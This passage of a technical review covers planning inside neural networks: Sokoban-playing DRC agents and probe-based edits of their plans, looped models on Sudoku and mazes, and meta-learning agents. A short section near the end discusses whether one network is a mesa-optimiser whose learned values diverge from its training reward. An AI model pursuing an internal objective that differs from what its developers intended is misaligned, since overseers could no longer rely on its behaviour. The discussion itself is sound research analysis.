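The LSTM result suggests that recurrent memory alone isn't enough to produce the effect. The gain is stronger evidence of planning than the scores in the table, but another kind of slow computation could also explain it. For example, the network might work gradually across the board, marking every square from which a box can never reach a target. The finished marks would help it avoid fatal pushes without considering any sequence of moves.

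In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the agent begins to benefit from eight extra computation steps within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grows on hard levels and shrinks on medium ones, possibly because the agent learns to solve the medium levels without the extra steps.

### When a strong bias helps

The VIN did poorly in Sokoban, but it initially learned faster than the DRC in Gridworld, the task it was designed for. In Gridworld, the agent has to reach a goal on a 32-by-32 grid without hitting obstacles, and the layout is new in every episode.

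| Agent | Levels solved after 1 million steps | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| VIN | 80% | 97% |
| DRC(3,3) | 30% | 99% |
| CNN | 3% | 90% |

The VIN already contains a procedure for spreading values from square to square, so it only has to learn what counts as an obstacle, what counts as a goal and how moves work. The DRC has to learn the procedure too, which takes longer, but it could learn a better one. Guez and colleagues cite similar results from another group's work on path planning. However, the final difference in Gridworld is only two percentage points, and the DRC has over 200 times as many parameters, so this is weak evidence that the VIN's structure limited its performance.

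One value for each square is enough in Gridworld, because the distance to the goal doesn't depend on anything that moves. In Sokoban, how useful it is to stand on a square depends on where the boxes are. On a board with 50 open squares, four boxes and a player can be arranged in about 10.6 million ways. A procedure that calculates one value per square is therefore a poor match for Sokoban, even if the rest of the network can partly make up for it.

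The DRC's structure suits Sokoban very well, although Guez and colleagues describe its biases as weak, which is fair in comparison with the VIN. Its memory has a place for every square, and nearby squares exchange information at every update. The step-by-step labelling of distances described earlier would be easy to run on such a memory. The flat LSTM had the same number of modules and ticks and slightly more parameters, but it solved 74% of the levels, compared with 99% for the DRC. Part of this gap may be due to the researchers compressing the board into 200 numbers before passing it to the LSTM, which could have discarded useful details.

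The plain CNN's results also suggest that spatial layout matters a lot. The CNN had neither memory nor repeated computation, but it beat the flat LSTM by 18 percentage points, while the DRC beat the CNN by seven. On five Atari games, where the memory's layout matches the problem less closely, DRC(3,3) did clearly better than the flat LSTM on two and about the same on the other three.

The designers of an RL² agent may not know the layout of the problem in advance. A grid-shaped memory is less suitable for a street map with irregular connections that the agent discovers as it explores. The Episodic Planning Network avoided this difficulty by using attention to connect related moves in its memory.

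### Why depth limits sequential computation

A layer computes all its outputs at once, using only the outputs of earlier layers. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, a network with a fixed number of layers can complete only a limited number of steps. Wider layers let the network do more calculations in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence.

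If nine layers label distances from a goal one move at a time, as in the earlier map example, they can't reach the tenth move, however wide they are. The route-joining method is a shortcut that can handle a route of 128 moves with seven layers. The number of layers a problem needs therefore depends on the extent to which its steps can run in parallel, and researchers suspect that many problems have no such shortcut.

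Computer scientists study what a network can compute in a single pass by asking what a circuit can compute if its depth stays fixed as its inputs grow. Standard transformers belong to classes of such circuits known as AC⁰ and TC⁰. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, conclude that these networks can't carry out complex algorithms in a single pass. Anokhin and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the results depend on unproven conjectures and on assumptions about numerical precision. The limits also concern problems of growing size. On a board of fixed size, a large enough network could in principle store answers that it has too few layers to compute, though it might need an enormous number of parameters.

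A looped or recurrent-depth network avoids the fixed limit by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, as a DRC does when given extra ticks.

### Looped networks on Sudoku and mazes

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the effect of depth on difficult Sudoku puzzles. Solving them can require a long chain of deductions, though it isn't planning, because the network doesn't take actions in an environment. A good conventional solver had to undo an average of 22 guesses per puzzle. Widening a transformer didn't help. Adding layers did, but even very deep transformers remained far from solving the puzzles reliably.

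Their alternative, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), has two modules that run repeatedly, one updating more often than the other. It learns from correct solutions and improves its answer over up to 16 rounds. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network that runs repeatedly. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a further version, InfiLoop.

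The table compares these networks on two tests, each with 1,000 original training puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme contains hard Sudokus. In Maze-Hard, the network must find the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze, and that path is more than 110 steps long. The scores are percentages of completely correct answers.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27 | 0 | 0 |
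| HRM | 27 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| TRM with attention | 7 | 74.7 | 85.3 |
| TRM without attention | 5 (Sudoku), 19 (maze) | 87.4 | 0 |
| InfiLoop | 7 | 97.9 | 87.4 |

The one-pass transformer is the same size as HRM, so parameter count doesn't explain why HRM does better. When Wang, Li and colleagues gave the transformer the full training set of 3.8 million Sudokus, its score rose only to 16.9%. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), looped networks keep reducing their errors over 16 steps, while the errors of a plain transformer and a conventional recurrent network hardly change.

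Making the repeated network larger doesn't necessarily help. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled TRM's layers and halved the number of repetitions in each cycle to keep the total depth similar, and its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. Larger networks probably overfit such a small training set, but Jolicoeur-Martineau acknowledges having no theory to support this. The network's structure also matters. Replacing attention with a fixed pattern of connections between squares improved TRM's score on the small Sudoku grid but reduced its maze score to zero.

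The training method also contributed a good deal. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an independent analysis of HRM by the organisation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. Training HRM to improve its answer over several rounds, with feedback on the correct answer after each, raised its score on the puzzles from 19% to 39%. Replacing an ordinary network with HRM's two-speed recursion raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. An agent trained by reward has no correct answer to compare its internal work with after each round, so a useful loop may be much harder for it to learn.

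Maze-Hard also demands less long computation than the length of its paths suggests. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that when HRM solves a maze, it nearly always does so in the earliest rounds. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that TRM also solves most mazes within the first few rounds. One round of TRM already contains 42 layers of computation, and attention may let it join parts of a route instead of following the path square by square. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) points out a flaw in the scores as well, which is that Maze-Hard accepts only one reference path even if another valid route exists.

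More loops can even make answers worse. When Li and colleagues ran a TRM on Sudoku-Extreme, its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1% by 1,872. (They trained this network on a different schedule from the TRM in the table.) The network kept changing its internal state after finding a solution, and 36 updates later it had lost about a fifth of its correct answers.

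InfiLoop replaces the usual rule, in which each new state overwrites the old one, with

$$h_t=h_{t-1}+\gamma_t\,(z_t-h_{t-1}).$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the old state, $z_t$ is the new state that the loop computes, and $\gamma_t$ is a number between 0 and 1. The network learns to set $\gamma_t$ from the contents of each new state. A value near 1 replaces the old state with the new one, while a value near 0 keeps the old state. In the same comparison, InfiLoop still had every solution 36 updates after finding it. A network that has to plan for a variable length of time therefore needs enough time to find a good result and a way to keep it.

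### Looped networks trained by reward

The networks in the puzzle table learned from correct answers. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a looped transformer on the unfiltered Sokoban levels and on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars aside so that one can leave the board. Their agent runs the same block up to 16 times before each action, stopping early once another run barely changes its action probabilities.

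The experiment compared a looped agent, which runs one block repeatedly, with a network that runs the block only once and another that has 16 blocks with separate weights. The 16-block network has 8 million parameters and the looped agent has half a million, but both can do the same amount of computation per action. In Sokoban, the looped agent succeeded about twice as often as the 16-block network, while the single-run network learned almost nothing. On 20 robotic manipulation tasks, most of which require less planning, the looped agent averaged 69.7% and the 16-block network 68.5%.

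Both kinds of task require enough sequential computation, but sharing weights across the loops helps greatly only in the puzzles. This seems to conflict with the DRC results, where a network with nine different modules, DRC(9,1), eventually did as well as one with three modules run three times. The two studies used different networks and training methods, and DRC(9,1) could also continue its computation from one action to the next.

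On levels it solved, the looped agent ran the block more times when more pushes remained, from about six times with one push left to more than ten with 19 left. On levels it failed, the number of runs had no clear relation to how much was left to do. Agents limited to four or eight runs did much worse, while an agent that always used 16 did no better than one that could stop early. Rusch and colleagues also found that the next push of an optimal solution became easier to read from the network's internal activity as the loops continued.

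The looped agent also beat a DRC(3,3), but the researchers had removed the DRC's memory between actions to match their own agent. Judging by the experiments of Anokhin and colleagues, this was a serious handicap. The looped agent's lack of memory also means that, unlike RL² agents, it can't remember what it discovers about a new task. Rusch and colleagues leave open how a variable number of loops would work with memory or in partially observed environments.

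## What planning looks like inside a Sokoban network

The looped agent of Rusch and colleagues contained readable information about its next push, but neither such information nor a gain from extra computing time proves that an agent plans. To show planning, researchers had to find a plan inside a network, change it, and check whether the agent then moved differently. Three studies did this with the DRC(3,3), a network from Guez and colleagues that runs three modules three times before each action. The studies aren't fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on all of them.

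### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on the unfiltered levels for 250 million steps. Each module of the network keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board. The researchers asked whether they could tell from a square's numbers in which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. The answer to each can be up, down, left, right or never.

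The researchers looked for the answers with linear probes. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. With 32 numbers and five answers, a probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan itself. For comparison, the researchers also trained linear probes directly on the picture of the board.

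They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, they averaged the score over the five answers. Probes on the second module's memory scored 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's steps, while probes on the board scored 0.25 and 0.23. When the probes could read a three-by-three block of squares, the score for box pushes rose only to 0.95 for memory, but to 0.52 for the board. The network therefore keeps most of what it encodes about a square's future at that square's own position in memory.

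Across the whole board, the answers form chains of arrows that usually connect boxes to targets and the agent to the boxes. The box chains contain far fewer mistakes than the agent chains, where most mistakes are in the steps the agent walks between pushes. Bush and colleagues infer that the network mainly plans the box routes and then adds the agent's steps where needed.

A high probe score isn't enough to show that the agent plans. The probes learned to predict what this particular agent would do, and an agent that acts from fixed habits can be predictable too.

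### How a plan grows

To watch plans form, the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The arrows predicted its later behaviour better as the ticks went by. In individual levels, chains, often several at once, grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. This is bidirectional search. It can save a lot of work, because two short searches that meet halfway usually cover fewer possibilities than one long search. Most planning programs in modern reinforcement learning search only forward. Sokoban suits bidirectional search unusually well because boxes and targets are obvious places to start.

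Some plans also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the first plan took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route for the box. In other levels, two chains initially led to the same target, and then one switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, a detour appeared. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. Chains formed even in levels with boxes and targets but no agent, though in some of these the plan later disappeared.

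Those are selected examples from hand-made levels. Bush and colleagues also ran a quantitative test. Each level in it has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. A second target is at the entrance, with a second box beside it. The agent starts next to this second box. Pushing it straight onto the entrance target earns a point but permanently blocks the corridor.

When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. It needed two idle steps to solve that many when the corridor was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen. During these steps, the planned path grew backward from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the agent changed its planned first push and pushed the box out of the way instead.

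This result weakens the explanation that idle steps only help the network mark squares from which a box can never reach a target. The fatal push puts the box on a target, and it is a mistake only because of what the agent has to do later, so marking those squares would not help the agent avoid it.

### Changing the plan

If the agent acts on these plans, editing them should change its route. The probes provide a way to edit them. Each possible answer $k$ has its own list of 32 weights, $w_k$. Adding this list to the memory $g_{x,y}$ at a square,

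$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k,$$

pushes the memory toward the pattern that the probe reads as $k$.

Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short way. They then edited the network's activations to mark the squares of the short way as "never" and the start of the long way with the appropriate direction, and counted how often the agent solved the level by the long way. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size to the activations instead. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five sets of probes.

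| Module edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random numbers | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, so disturbing the memory along the short way can sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. Their results also varied greatly from one set of numbers to the next. The trained probes did much better in most cases, but their advantage was modest for box routes in the first module. The success rate dropped when the edit didn't include writing "never" on the short way, especially for the agent's own path.

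Another experiment is more convincing because the edit helped the agent rather than misled it. The researchers built 200 levels with the same kind of blocked-corridor trap. The agent solved none of them without extra time and most of them with it. The researchers then wrote one later step into the agent's memory, the step onto the target at the corridor entrance. With this edit, the agent solved levels it otherwise failed. The edit didn't include moving the box, but the agent moved it out of the way, which it had to do to take the later step.

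The edit worked very well in the second module. Writing the box's new direction directly into that module worked no better than writing random numbers, although it did work in the third. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks its plans for conflicts in the second module or between the second and third.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* describes a tougher test on 24,000 moments from the hard levels. Its probe for box directions could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Using this probe to edit the agent's memory changed its behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the requested pushes would have been disastrous, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level. This raised the success rate to 82.5%.

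Edits to the agent's own direction worked in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by a looser count, far below the 90 to 99% in the hand-made levels. One likely reason is that the agent's planned path matters only while it is walking freely, since a planned push already fixes where it must go. When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

### Walking in circles to gain time

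In normal play, the agent isn't given idle steps, and in this version of the game it loses 0.1 points per move. Yet the network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* sometimes walks in a loop, returning to the same square without touching a box. The researchers recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps, when one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

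They suspected that the loops give the network time to compute. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score for box pushes was 51.1% at the start of a loop and 68.1% at the same point in other episodes, so loops tended to begin when the plan was poor. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 elsewhere. Plans also grew faster during loops, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37 elsewhere.

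Forcing the agent to idle for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early loops. In another test, the agent was made to idle just as it was about to begin a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.

Finally, they retrained the network with an extra action that did nothing and carried a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agent used the action, while the total number of steps it spent idling or looping stayed roughly constant. Some loops are probably accidents. But training penalized wasted steps, so their persistence suggests that the extra computation gains the agent more reward than it loses.

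In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. The agent had evidently learned from reward to wait for a better plan in some situations, but not reliably enough. The strategy also depends on memory between actions, because a network that restarted its computation at every step would gain nothing by walking in circles.

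### Two routes on a small board

The probes show where the network stores its plan but not how it builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked this out in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) from the weights of the network that had learned to walk in loops.

The memory of a DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, 32 in each module, and each channel holds one number for every square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that many are readable without a probe. In a channel for pushing down, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will go down. They identified 59 "path channels", which carry parts of the planned routes of the boxes, the agent or both.

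To test these labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step. The success rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels erased.

A small board shows how these channels produce a plan. It is a simplified version of one that the researchers used. Suppose this is part of a larger board, with enough room for the agent to get behind the box:

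| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A (box) | B | C |
| Centre | D | E | F |
| Bottom | G | H | I (target) |

The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The network handles this choice roughly as follows:

1. **Starting the chains.** The network recognises the box and the target, and high values appear next to them. On A, both "down" and "right" become active. Near the target, "right" becomes active on H and "down" on F, because those are the two possible last pushes.
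2. **Extending them.** A box pushed down from A lands on D, so the activity for "down" spreads from A to D. A box pushed right from H must have come from somewhere, so the activity for "right" spreads backward from H to G. The other route grows in the same way, forward from A to B and backward from F to C.
3. **Joining them.** A box pushed down from D lands on G, where "right" is already active. The first route is now complete. On the other side, a push from B lands on C, where "down" is active.
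4. **Stopping.** The target and the walls add negative values, which keep the chains from running past the target or into an obstacle.
5. **Choosing.** On A, "down" and "right" suppress each other. The one with the slightly higher value soon silences the other, and the rest of the plan settles around the winner.

The weights that carry out steps 2 and 3 form small grids called kernels, which determine how the activity on one square affects its neighbours. Some kernels extend a chain in a straight line, and others make it turn. The kernels for straight lines are stronger, so a chain usually turns only when it can't continue straight. To check step 5, the researchers removed the connections between "down" and "right" on a board with two equally good routes, and both routes then stayed active.

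Now suppose there is a wall on G. The network may still start along the "down" route, but the wall produces a negative value in the "down" channel. The same kernels that spread positive values also spread negative ones, so the negative value travels back from G to D and then to A, where it weakens "down" until "right" is stronger. Programmers call this switch from one route to another backtracking.

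Taufeeque and colleagues observed this on a much larger board, where a chain growing backward from the target ran into a wall. When they forced the negative value at the wall to be positive, the chain didn't retreat, and the network's final plan went through the wall. They repeated the edit in cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones. Imminent moves also receive negative values from the competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

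The separate channels for distant moves also help when two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network keeps the later push in a channel for distant moves, where it doesn't compete with the earlier one. After the earlier push, the network transfers the later one to a channel for imminent moves.

The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four networks trained from different random starting weights, so the procedure is not specific to one training run. The pattern of competition was clearer in some of the networks than in others.

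### When planning appears in training

The competition between directions developed early. Taufeeque and colleagues examined saved copies of the network and found that the connections had the right pattern by about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the two billion training steps. After that, the connections grew stronger but the pattern stayed the same.

This fits the other evidence on timing. The same network gained most of its ability to benefit from idle steps within its first 70 million training steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their own agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. The easier it was to read plans from a copy, the more extra medium levels it solved when given five idle steps. The copies that benefited from idle steps were also those whose plans improved during them.

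Many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation alone would be weak evidence. The correlation and the edits together make it likely that extra time helps by improving the plans.

The DRC(3,3) that walks in loops has only 1.29 million parameters, and it had the beginnings of its planning procedure almost from the start of training. So in Sokoban, a suitable kind of network doesn't need to be large or train for especially long to learn to plan. Further training still helped considerably, raising the success rate on medium levels from 47.9% at 100 million steps to 76.6% at two billion.

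### Search or a specialised heuristic

The three studies disagree about what to call this procedure. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reserves the word "search" for a process that compares several plans by their value. The researchers concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this. They had found neither two plans in the memory at the same time nor a number that represented the value of a plan. The levels where extra time helped were also not the ones where a standard search program had to examine more positions.

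The board with two routes answers the first objection, since both routes are active until one suppresses the other. In the later paper, four of the same researchers liken the values in the path channels to estimates of how good each move is. Targets raise these values, obstacles lower them, and the network picks the move with the highest value.

But these values don't always favor the shorter route, even though every extra step reduces the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory at the start of a level, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of completion, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, it chose the shorter one.

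The network normally finds short routes because they connect sooner, and connecting early gives a route an advantage. Its choice depends more on timing than on a comparison of scores. This works well in ordinary play, where all routes start growing at about the same time.

The network's procedure is also adapted to boards of the size it trained on. In long zigzag corridors, the network succeeded on boards up to 15 squares wide and failed on larger ones, no matter how many idle steps it had. An ordinary search program would only need more time on the larger boards. In the network, the activity fades as a chain gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the memory-update weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide. Larger increases could make the activity chaotic.

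Even so, the network is more than a heuristic policy. It assembles routes it has never taken, discards those that hit obstacles, and acts on the one that remains. By Bush and colleagues' definition, it forms plans, evaluates them by their consequences and follows them. The evaluation is narrow, mostly concerning whether a route is possible and how soon it connects, so "a specialised form of search" seems a fair description.

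Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their network settles whether an agent can be a mesa-optimiser, the kind of learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. As evidence, they cite its internal planning and its learned values, which differ from the training reward by leaving out the penalty for each step. They regard this difference as harmless.

The evidence supports them fairly well for the task of getting one box to one target. It supports them less well for a whole level, because much of the difficulty of Sokoban comes from boxes getting in each other's way. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. Small changes to an obstacle or to the agent's position sometimes change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

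The definition of a mesa-optimiser also requires an objective represented inside the system. In this network, the objective seems to consist of the weights that start chains at boxes and targets and the weights that select among those chains, though it is debatable whether this counts as a represented objective. The network does show that ordinary reward training can produce an internal procedure that evaluates alternatives, which was the less certain part of the worry about mesa-optimisers in 2019.

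### Which ingredients the network could do without

The DRC(3,3) has repeated ticks, memory between actions, and a memory shaped like the board, and it was trained on hundreds of thousands of levels. Any of these might matter for learning to plan, but experiments with other networks suggest that repeated ticks and memory between actions help but aren't essential.

Planning doesn't require several ticks per action. Bush and colleagues report evidence of it in a DRC(9,1), which has only one tick, as well as in a DRC(1,9). *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* examines a DRC(1,1). A probe read this network's planned box pushes with an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels. The probe predicted the next few moves well but distant moves less well than in the larger network. The DRC(1,1)'s plans also improved with idle steps, and it also walked in loops.

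Memory may not be necessary either. Both groups found signs of planning in a ResNet, which has no memory. In the 2024 experiments, editing its internal plan changed its behaviour. The network can't use idle steps, so it has to do all its planning in one pass through its layers.

In the later replication, however, the ResNet had 3.07 million parameters, not 52.6 million, and the DRC(3,3) had 1.29 million. Guez and colleagues confirmed that these networks were comparable in size to their own and that some of their published numbers were typographical errors. The ResNet that the DRC outperformed was therefore probably only somewhat larger, but the DRC's advantage was still substantial. After two billion steps, the replicated DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of the medium levels, compared with 59.4% for the ResNet.

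All of these networks process the board with convolutions, so a route can spread from square to square. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of planning in a DRC that played Mini PacMan, but this is the same kind of network playing another grid game. They write that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

The rules also stay the same in all the Sokoban experiments, so the kernels can have the length of a push built into them. If a push moved a box two squares in some tasks and one in others, the same kernels would produce wrong plans, and extra time would not correct them. An agent that had just discovered the rule for its current task would need its memory to control how the chains grow. The Episodic Planning Network could do something like this because it drew the connections between places from its stored experiences, while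 the DRC has them in its weights.

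## Training tasks and model size

During a task, an agent only has to work out what differs from one task to the next, and in Sokoban only the layout differed. The choice of training tasks may therefore matter more for planning than the size of the network. Their effects are hard to separate, however, because researchers who build larger agents usually also train them on more tasks.

### When a heuristic policy stops being enough

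Training on varied layouts alone does little to make an agent plan instead of relying on heuristics. No network can store a move for every possible Sokoban position, but a rule such as "push the nearest box toward the nearest free target" applies to all of them. A DRC(1,1) without lasting memory probably used rules like this to solve most of the unfiltered levels.

A rule that chooses pushes without looking ahead does worse when levels have dead ends. If it picks a safe push 98% of the time and the agent can undo its mistakes, they only waste time. But if every mistake makes the level unsolvable, the rule solves 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of the levels that take 20 pushes, and only 36% of those that take 50. An agent that looks ahead can catch some of these mistakes before it makes them.

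The distance of the consequences also matters. If the safety of a push depends on which of 14 distant squares are open, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible arrangements. One simple rule may cover most of them, such as that all 14 squares must be open. When the safe arrangements follow no simple pattern, a procedure that traces the route is much more compact than a list of exceptions.

Goals that change within an episode make stored routes less useful. On a map with 30 places and one fixed goal, an agent that stores routes needs to know the right move from 29 places. If any place can become the goal, it needs to know the right move for 870 pairs of place and goal. But if each place has three possible moves, an agent that knows where all 90 moves lead can plan a route for every pair.

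These features give planning an advantage, but agents may still fail to learn to plan. StreetLearn had new maps and moving goals, yet agents with ordinary memories did poorly on it.

### Fewer levels and more boxes

Guez and colleagues trained DRC networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 of the unfiltered Sokoban levels and tested them on the same new levels. They compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1), which has only one module and one tick per action. With 10,000 training levels, DRC(1,1)'s success rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on the new levels than on the training levels. This generalisation gap was 6.5 points for DRC(3,3).

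The larger network did not generalise less, although one might have expected it to memorise more. The same pattern appeared in Boxworld, a game in which the agent collects coloured keys and opens boxes of matching colours. Each key works only once, so opening the wrong box can make the goal unreachable.

Perhaps DRC(3,3) had learned a procedure that works on any board, while DRC(1,1) relied more on patterns in the levels it had seen. The scores don't show whether that procedure was planning. Bush and colleagues later found plans inside a DRC(3,3), but they had trained it on the full set of levels.

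The networks trained on 1,000 levels also solved a smaller share of their training levels than the networks trained on larger sets solved of theirs. Supervised learning, where a network learns from correct answers, usually shows the opposite pattern, because a small dataset is easier to fit. Guez and colleagues think exploration explains the difference. An agent trained by reward learns little from a level it never solves, and a large collection gives it a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones.

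This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the 1,000 levels were a random sample, they included about the same proportion of easy levels as the full set, but they may have lacked a steady supply of *new* easy levels. An agent can memorise the solutions to a few easy levels, but to keep solving new ones it has to learn something that also helps with harder levels.

Exploration can't explain the whole difference between the two networks. Guez and colleagues also trained both to copy an expert's moves, so neither had to discover solutions. On small datasets, the networks made similar numbers of errors in training, but DRC(3,3) again did better on new levels.

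In another test, networks trained on levels with four boxes were given levels with more. Seven boxes and a player can be arranged on a board with 50 open squares in about 4.3 billion ways, roughly 400 times as many as with four boxes. DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% of its performance with seven boxes and still solved over 90% of the levels, while DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. I2A, the agent with a built-in simulation of the game, lost 34% in its developers' version of this test.

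Planning a route for each box would help DRC(3,3) with the extra boxes, but so would a good rule for pushing one box at a time, as long as the boxes rarely get in each other's way. The result is therefore better evidence that DRC(3,3) learned something general than that it learned to plan.

### A larger network or a deeper computation

DRC(3,3), which Guez and colleagues call the larger network, has only about 300,000 (17%) more parameters than DRC(1,1). It also does about three times as much computation per action and runs nine module updates in sequence, compared with one in DRC(1,1). Any of these differences could explain why DRC(3,3) generalises better.

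Most of the parameters are in the layers that process the image and choose the action, outside the repeated modules. Judging by the published totals, each module has about 145,000 parameters. DRC(3,3) therefore has three times as many parameters as DRC(1,1) in its repeated modules, and three times as much memory.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Module updates in sequence per action | Numbers in memory for each square |
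|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1.75 | 1 | 32 |
| DRC(1,9) | 1.75 | 9 | 32 |
| DRC(3,3) | 2.04 | 9 | 96 |
| DRC(9,1) | about 2.9 | 9 | 288 |

The size of DRC(9,1) in the table is an estimate based on the size of one module.

DRC(1,9) would be a useful control because it has the size and memory of DRC(1,1) but as many sequential updates as DRC(3,3). When trained on all 900,000 levels, it did worse than DRC(3,3), so sequential computation isn't all that matters there. But Guez and colleagues used only DRC(1,1) and DRC(3,3) in the experiments with fewer levels and extra boxes, so we can't tell whether the better generalisation in those experiments came from depth, memory or the additional parameters.

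### From recognising tasks to learning them

An agent needs an inner learning procedure that can pick up new rules before it can plan with them. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, studied how such procedures depend on the number of training tasks. They used image classification, which involves no actions or rewards and is easier to analyse.

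They created the tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task mixed the pixels of every image in its own fixed way and shuffled the ten labels, so in one task the label for every 3 might be 7. A transformer received a sequence of images from a single task and had to predict each label before seeing it. As the researchers increased the number of training tasks, the network's behaviour went through three stages:

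| Number of training tasks | Behaviour on a training task | Behaviour on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Correct from the start | Does not learn |
| Medium | Improves with examples | Does not learn |
| Large | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

In the medium range, the network appears to learn but uses the examples only to recognise which familiar task it faces. The agents in the 2016 two-step task needed to do only this. The transformer reached the last stage only when it was large enough and trained on at least 8,192 tasks. It could then also learn from pictures of clothing, although it had trained only on digits.

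More tasks also made training harder. The network could train for tens of thousands of steps with almost no progress before it suddenly began to learn from examples, and this plateau grew longer with more tasks. Kirsch and colleagues eliminated the plateau by using the same arrangement of labels in a fraction of each training batch. The network memorised that arrangement first, then learned the general procedure. Easy levels may have helped similarly in Sokoban.

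Kirsch and colleagues also compared several types of network and found that the size of the memory state predicted how well a network learned new tasks better than the number of parameters did. A recurrent network has to store everything it learns during a task in a fixed set of numbers. A transformer keeps information about every step, so the size of its state grows as

$$N_S\propto N_K\,N_L\,N_T,$$

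where $N_K$ is the size of the vectors it stores in each layer, $N_L$ the number of layers and $N_T$ the length of the sequence. With 64 numbers per vector, six layers and 1,000 steps, that is on the order of 384,000 numbers. A recurrent network with 1,000 memory units has 1,000 numbers, however long the task lasts.

After 99 examples of a new digit task, the transformer got 73.7% of the next labels right, while a recurrent LSTM got 25.4%. Guessing would get 10%. An agent that plans on a new map has to remember the map, so memory could limit it in the same way. But the experiment tested learning rather than planning, and a network can become very good at learning labels without predicting what an action will do.

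### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind scaled up tasks, memory and network size together in its Adaptive Agent, or AdA (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). AdA trains with a version of RL² in XLand, a simulated 3D environment that it sees from a first-person view. Each task combines a world, which has its own terrain and objects, with a game, which has a goal and a set of rules. Under one rule, for example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might disappear when they come near each other, and a purple cube might appear. AdA receives the goal as an input, but some or all of the details of the rules can be hidden, so it has to discover them by experimenting.

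Each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA keeps its memory. For most of training, AdA had between one and six attempts at each task. Its score improved with additional attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it also improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

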